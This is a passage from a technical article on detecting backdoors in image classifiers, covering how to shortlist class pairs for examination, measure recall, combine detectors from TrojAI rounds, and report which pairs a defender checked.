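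A useful test would report recall separately for each number of classes, each type of attack and trigger, and each level of poisoning. It would also use models from a different source than those used to design the ranking. One TrojAI team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 models but poorly on models from rounds 2 and 4, although all three rounds involved the same task.

The number of models limits what such a test can establish. If the true pair is on the shortlist in all 20 models, the recall could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a recall below 95% at the same confidence, a researcher would need 59 models with no misses. The ranking step is usually quick, so most of the work would be training 59 backdoored models for every combination of class count and attack type.

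### Comparing the safeguards

Suppose a defender of a 1,000-class model has examined a shortlist of 1,000 pairs with 60% recall and has time to examine another 1,000. The table compares ways of choosing the second 1,000, again assuming 90% detection for examined pairs, a 5% prior and a 5% false-alarm rate. In practice, examining more pairs would raise the false-alarm rate somewhat.

| Choice of the extra 1,000 pairs | Recall | Detection | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
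|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% | 2.5% |
| At random | 60.04% | 54% | 2.5% |
| The next 1,000 in the same ranking, with the invented ranks above | 70% | 63% | 2.0% |
| Another signal with partly shared misses | 70% | 63% | 2.0% |
| Harmful pairs, if attackers choose one of them half the time | 80% | 72% | 1.5% |
| Another signal with independent misses | 84% | 76% | 1.3% |

Adding random pairs to the shortlist hardly helps against a single-pair backdoor. A random sample of 1,000 of the 999,000 pairs has about a 0.1% chance of including the true pair, so if the shortlist already catches 60% of these backdoors, the sample adds only about 0.04 percentage points. The sample helps much more when the backdoor uses many pairs. An all-to-all backdoor in this model uses 1,000, and the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. An attacker can't lower these odds by studying the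 ranking, because the sample doesn't depend on it.

The simplest safeguard is a longer shortlist, and how much it helps depends on where the missed pairs rank. Doubling the list helps a lot if most of them are just below the cutoff. But if the attacker has pushed the true pair to the bottom of the ranking, the added pairs are no more likely to include it than a random sample of the same size, and possibly less likely.

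Another ranking signal helps to the extent that it misses backdoors in different models. In the table, "partly shared" means the two signals' misses have a correlation of 0.6. This value is a guess, but it is plausible because Reese and colleagues report average correlations above 0.6 between the outputs of detectors entered in the same TrojAI round, and some pairs of detectors were almost identical.

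TrojAI's attempts to combine detectors had mixed results. Some combinations did well on the models used to build them and much worse on new ones. In a later analysis of round 3, a combination of five detectors from three teams did better than any combination from a single team and about as well as all 17 available detectors together. These experiments combined final verdicts, so they support the use of unrelated methods only indirectly. A defender who combines shortlists should examine every pair on either list. Keeping only the pairs on both would cut recall from 60% to 36% if the misses were independent.

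Examining the most harmful pairs first protects the buyer against the attacks that matter most, wherever those pairs fall in the ranking. Suppose a company uses the 1,283-person YouTube Face model to control access to a building, and only five of those people may enter the server room. There are 5 × 1,278 = 6,390 pairs that would let in one of the other 1,278 people. At 14.6 seconds each, examining them all would take 26 hours, compared with 278 days for every pair in the model.

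Shortlisting is difficult because it requires predicting what an attacker would want. *BEAGLE* leaves out backdoors between classes that people can hardly tell apart, on the assumption that they probably wouldn't benefit an attacker. That assumption would be dangerous for speed-limit signs that differ in one digit. The harmful pairs may also be the ones with natural triggers, so putting them first is likely to raise more false alarms.

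Reporting which pairs the defender examined lets the buyer judge the result, though it doesn't improve detection. The report should give the number of pairs and how the defender chose them, the kinds and sizes of trigger covered, the success rate required, and the recall of the ranking on comparable models, if anyone has measured it. "No patch trigger found for 2,000 of 999,000 pairs" is a much narrower statement than "no backdoor found". It also lets a second examiner focus on the other 997,000 pairs, or on other kinds of trigger, such as filters and warping.
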